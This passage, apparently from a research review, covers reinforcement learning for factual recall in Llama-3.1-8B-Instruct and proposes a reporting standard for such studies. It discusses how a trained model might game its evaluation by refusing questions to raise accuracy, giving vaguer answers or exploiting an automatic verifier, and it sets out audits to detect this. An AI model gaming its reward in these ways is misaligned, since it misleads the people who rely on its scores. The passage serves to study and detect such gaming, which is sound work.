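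Reinforcement learning can improve recall when the reward uses known answers. In *Beyond Reasoning*, Yang, Zang and colleagues (2026) trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to answer short questions without writing out any reasoning. A correct answer earned 1 and anything else earned 0. They removed test questions about facts that appeared in the training questions, so the model could not improve by memorising those facts.

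| Question set | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | 30.2% | 46.4% |
| TriviaQA | 63.5% | 69.9% |
| PopQA | 23.5% | 31.4% |
| SimpleQA | 5.4% | 4.7% |

These percentages count every question, so the model could not raise them by refusing. The gains came mostly from facts that the model already had some chance of producing. Yang and colleagues sampled 128 answers from the untrained model to each question it had failed. After training, the model correctly answered about 52% of the questions for which 9 to 16 samples had been right, but only 6% to 13% of those for which none had been. Given 256 attempts, the untrained model could usually produce the answers that the trained model gave on its first attempt.

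Rare correct answers were important. Questions with no correct answer in 128 samples made up about 18% of the training data, but training on them alone produced about 83% of the full gain. The model occasionally answered one of these questions correctly during training, and the reward made that answer more common.

A reward for agreement would work against this process by favouring common answers. Binary RAR rewards a refusal as much as a rare correct answer, which may explain why it reduced errors without improving recall. The failure on SimpleQA suggests that even known answers help little when the model almost never produces a correct one.

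### A reporting standard

Amatya and colleagues recommend that future comparisons use a common evaluation and report claim counts, abstention rates and scores that account for relevance. The evidence supports a few further recommendations.

| What to report, before and after training | What it helps to detect |
|---|---|
| Average training reward | A run too short to test the method |
| Supported and unsupported claims per answer | Higher precision from shorter answers |
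| Abstention rate, and the score for answers without claims | Higher accuracy from refusing questions |
| Correct answers as a share of all questions, with and without permission to decline | Fewer attempts presented as better recall |
| Relevant supported claims, and coverage of the points the question requires | Filler and missing information |
| Shares of exact, vague but true, and wrong answers | Loss of specificity |
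| Scores from a verifier not used in training, with different evidence | Adaptation to one verifier |
| Human judgments of a sample from both models | Changes in the verifier's error rate |

These comparisons lack a simple test of specificity, which would use questions with exact known answers, such as the year a bridge opened. The model would have improved if it gave more correct years and fewer wrong ones, but would have become vaguer if it gave fewer of both and more answers like "in the 1910s."

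The sample that humans check needs to include answers from before and after training. Yang and colleagues compared their automatic judge with human annotators on 200 such answers. Agreement rose from 89% before training to 95% after, and the judge never accepted an answer the humans rejected. If the model had learned to exploit the judge, agreement should have fallen.

Long answers would require a larger audit because people disagree more about individual claims. Suppose humans confirm about 65% of a verifier's rejections, as in the VeriScore audit. Even if the annotators made no mistakes, a study would need to check roughly 175 rejected claims from each model for a measured difference of ten percentage points to be statistically significant. It would also need to check accepted claims, because they would include any false claims that a model got past the verifier.
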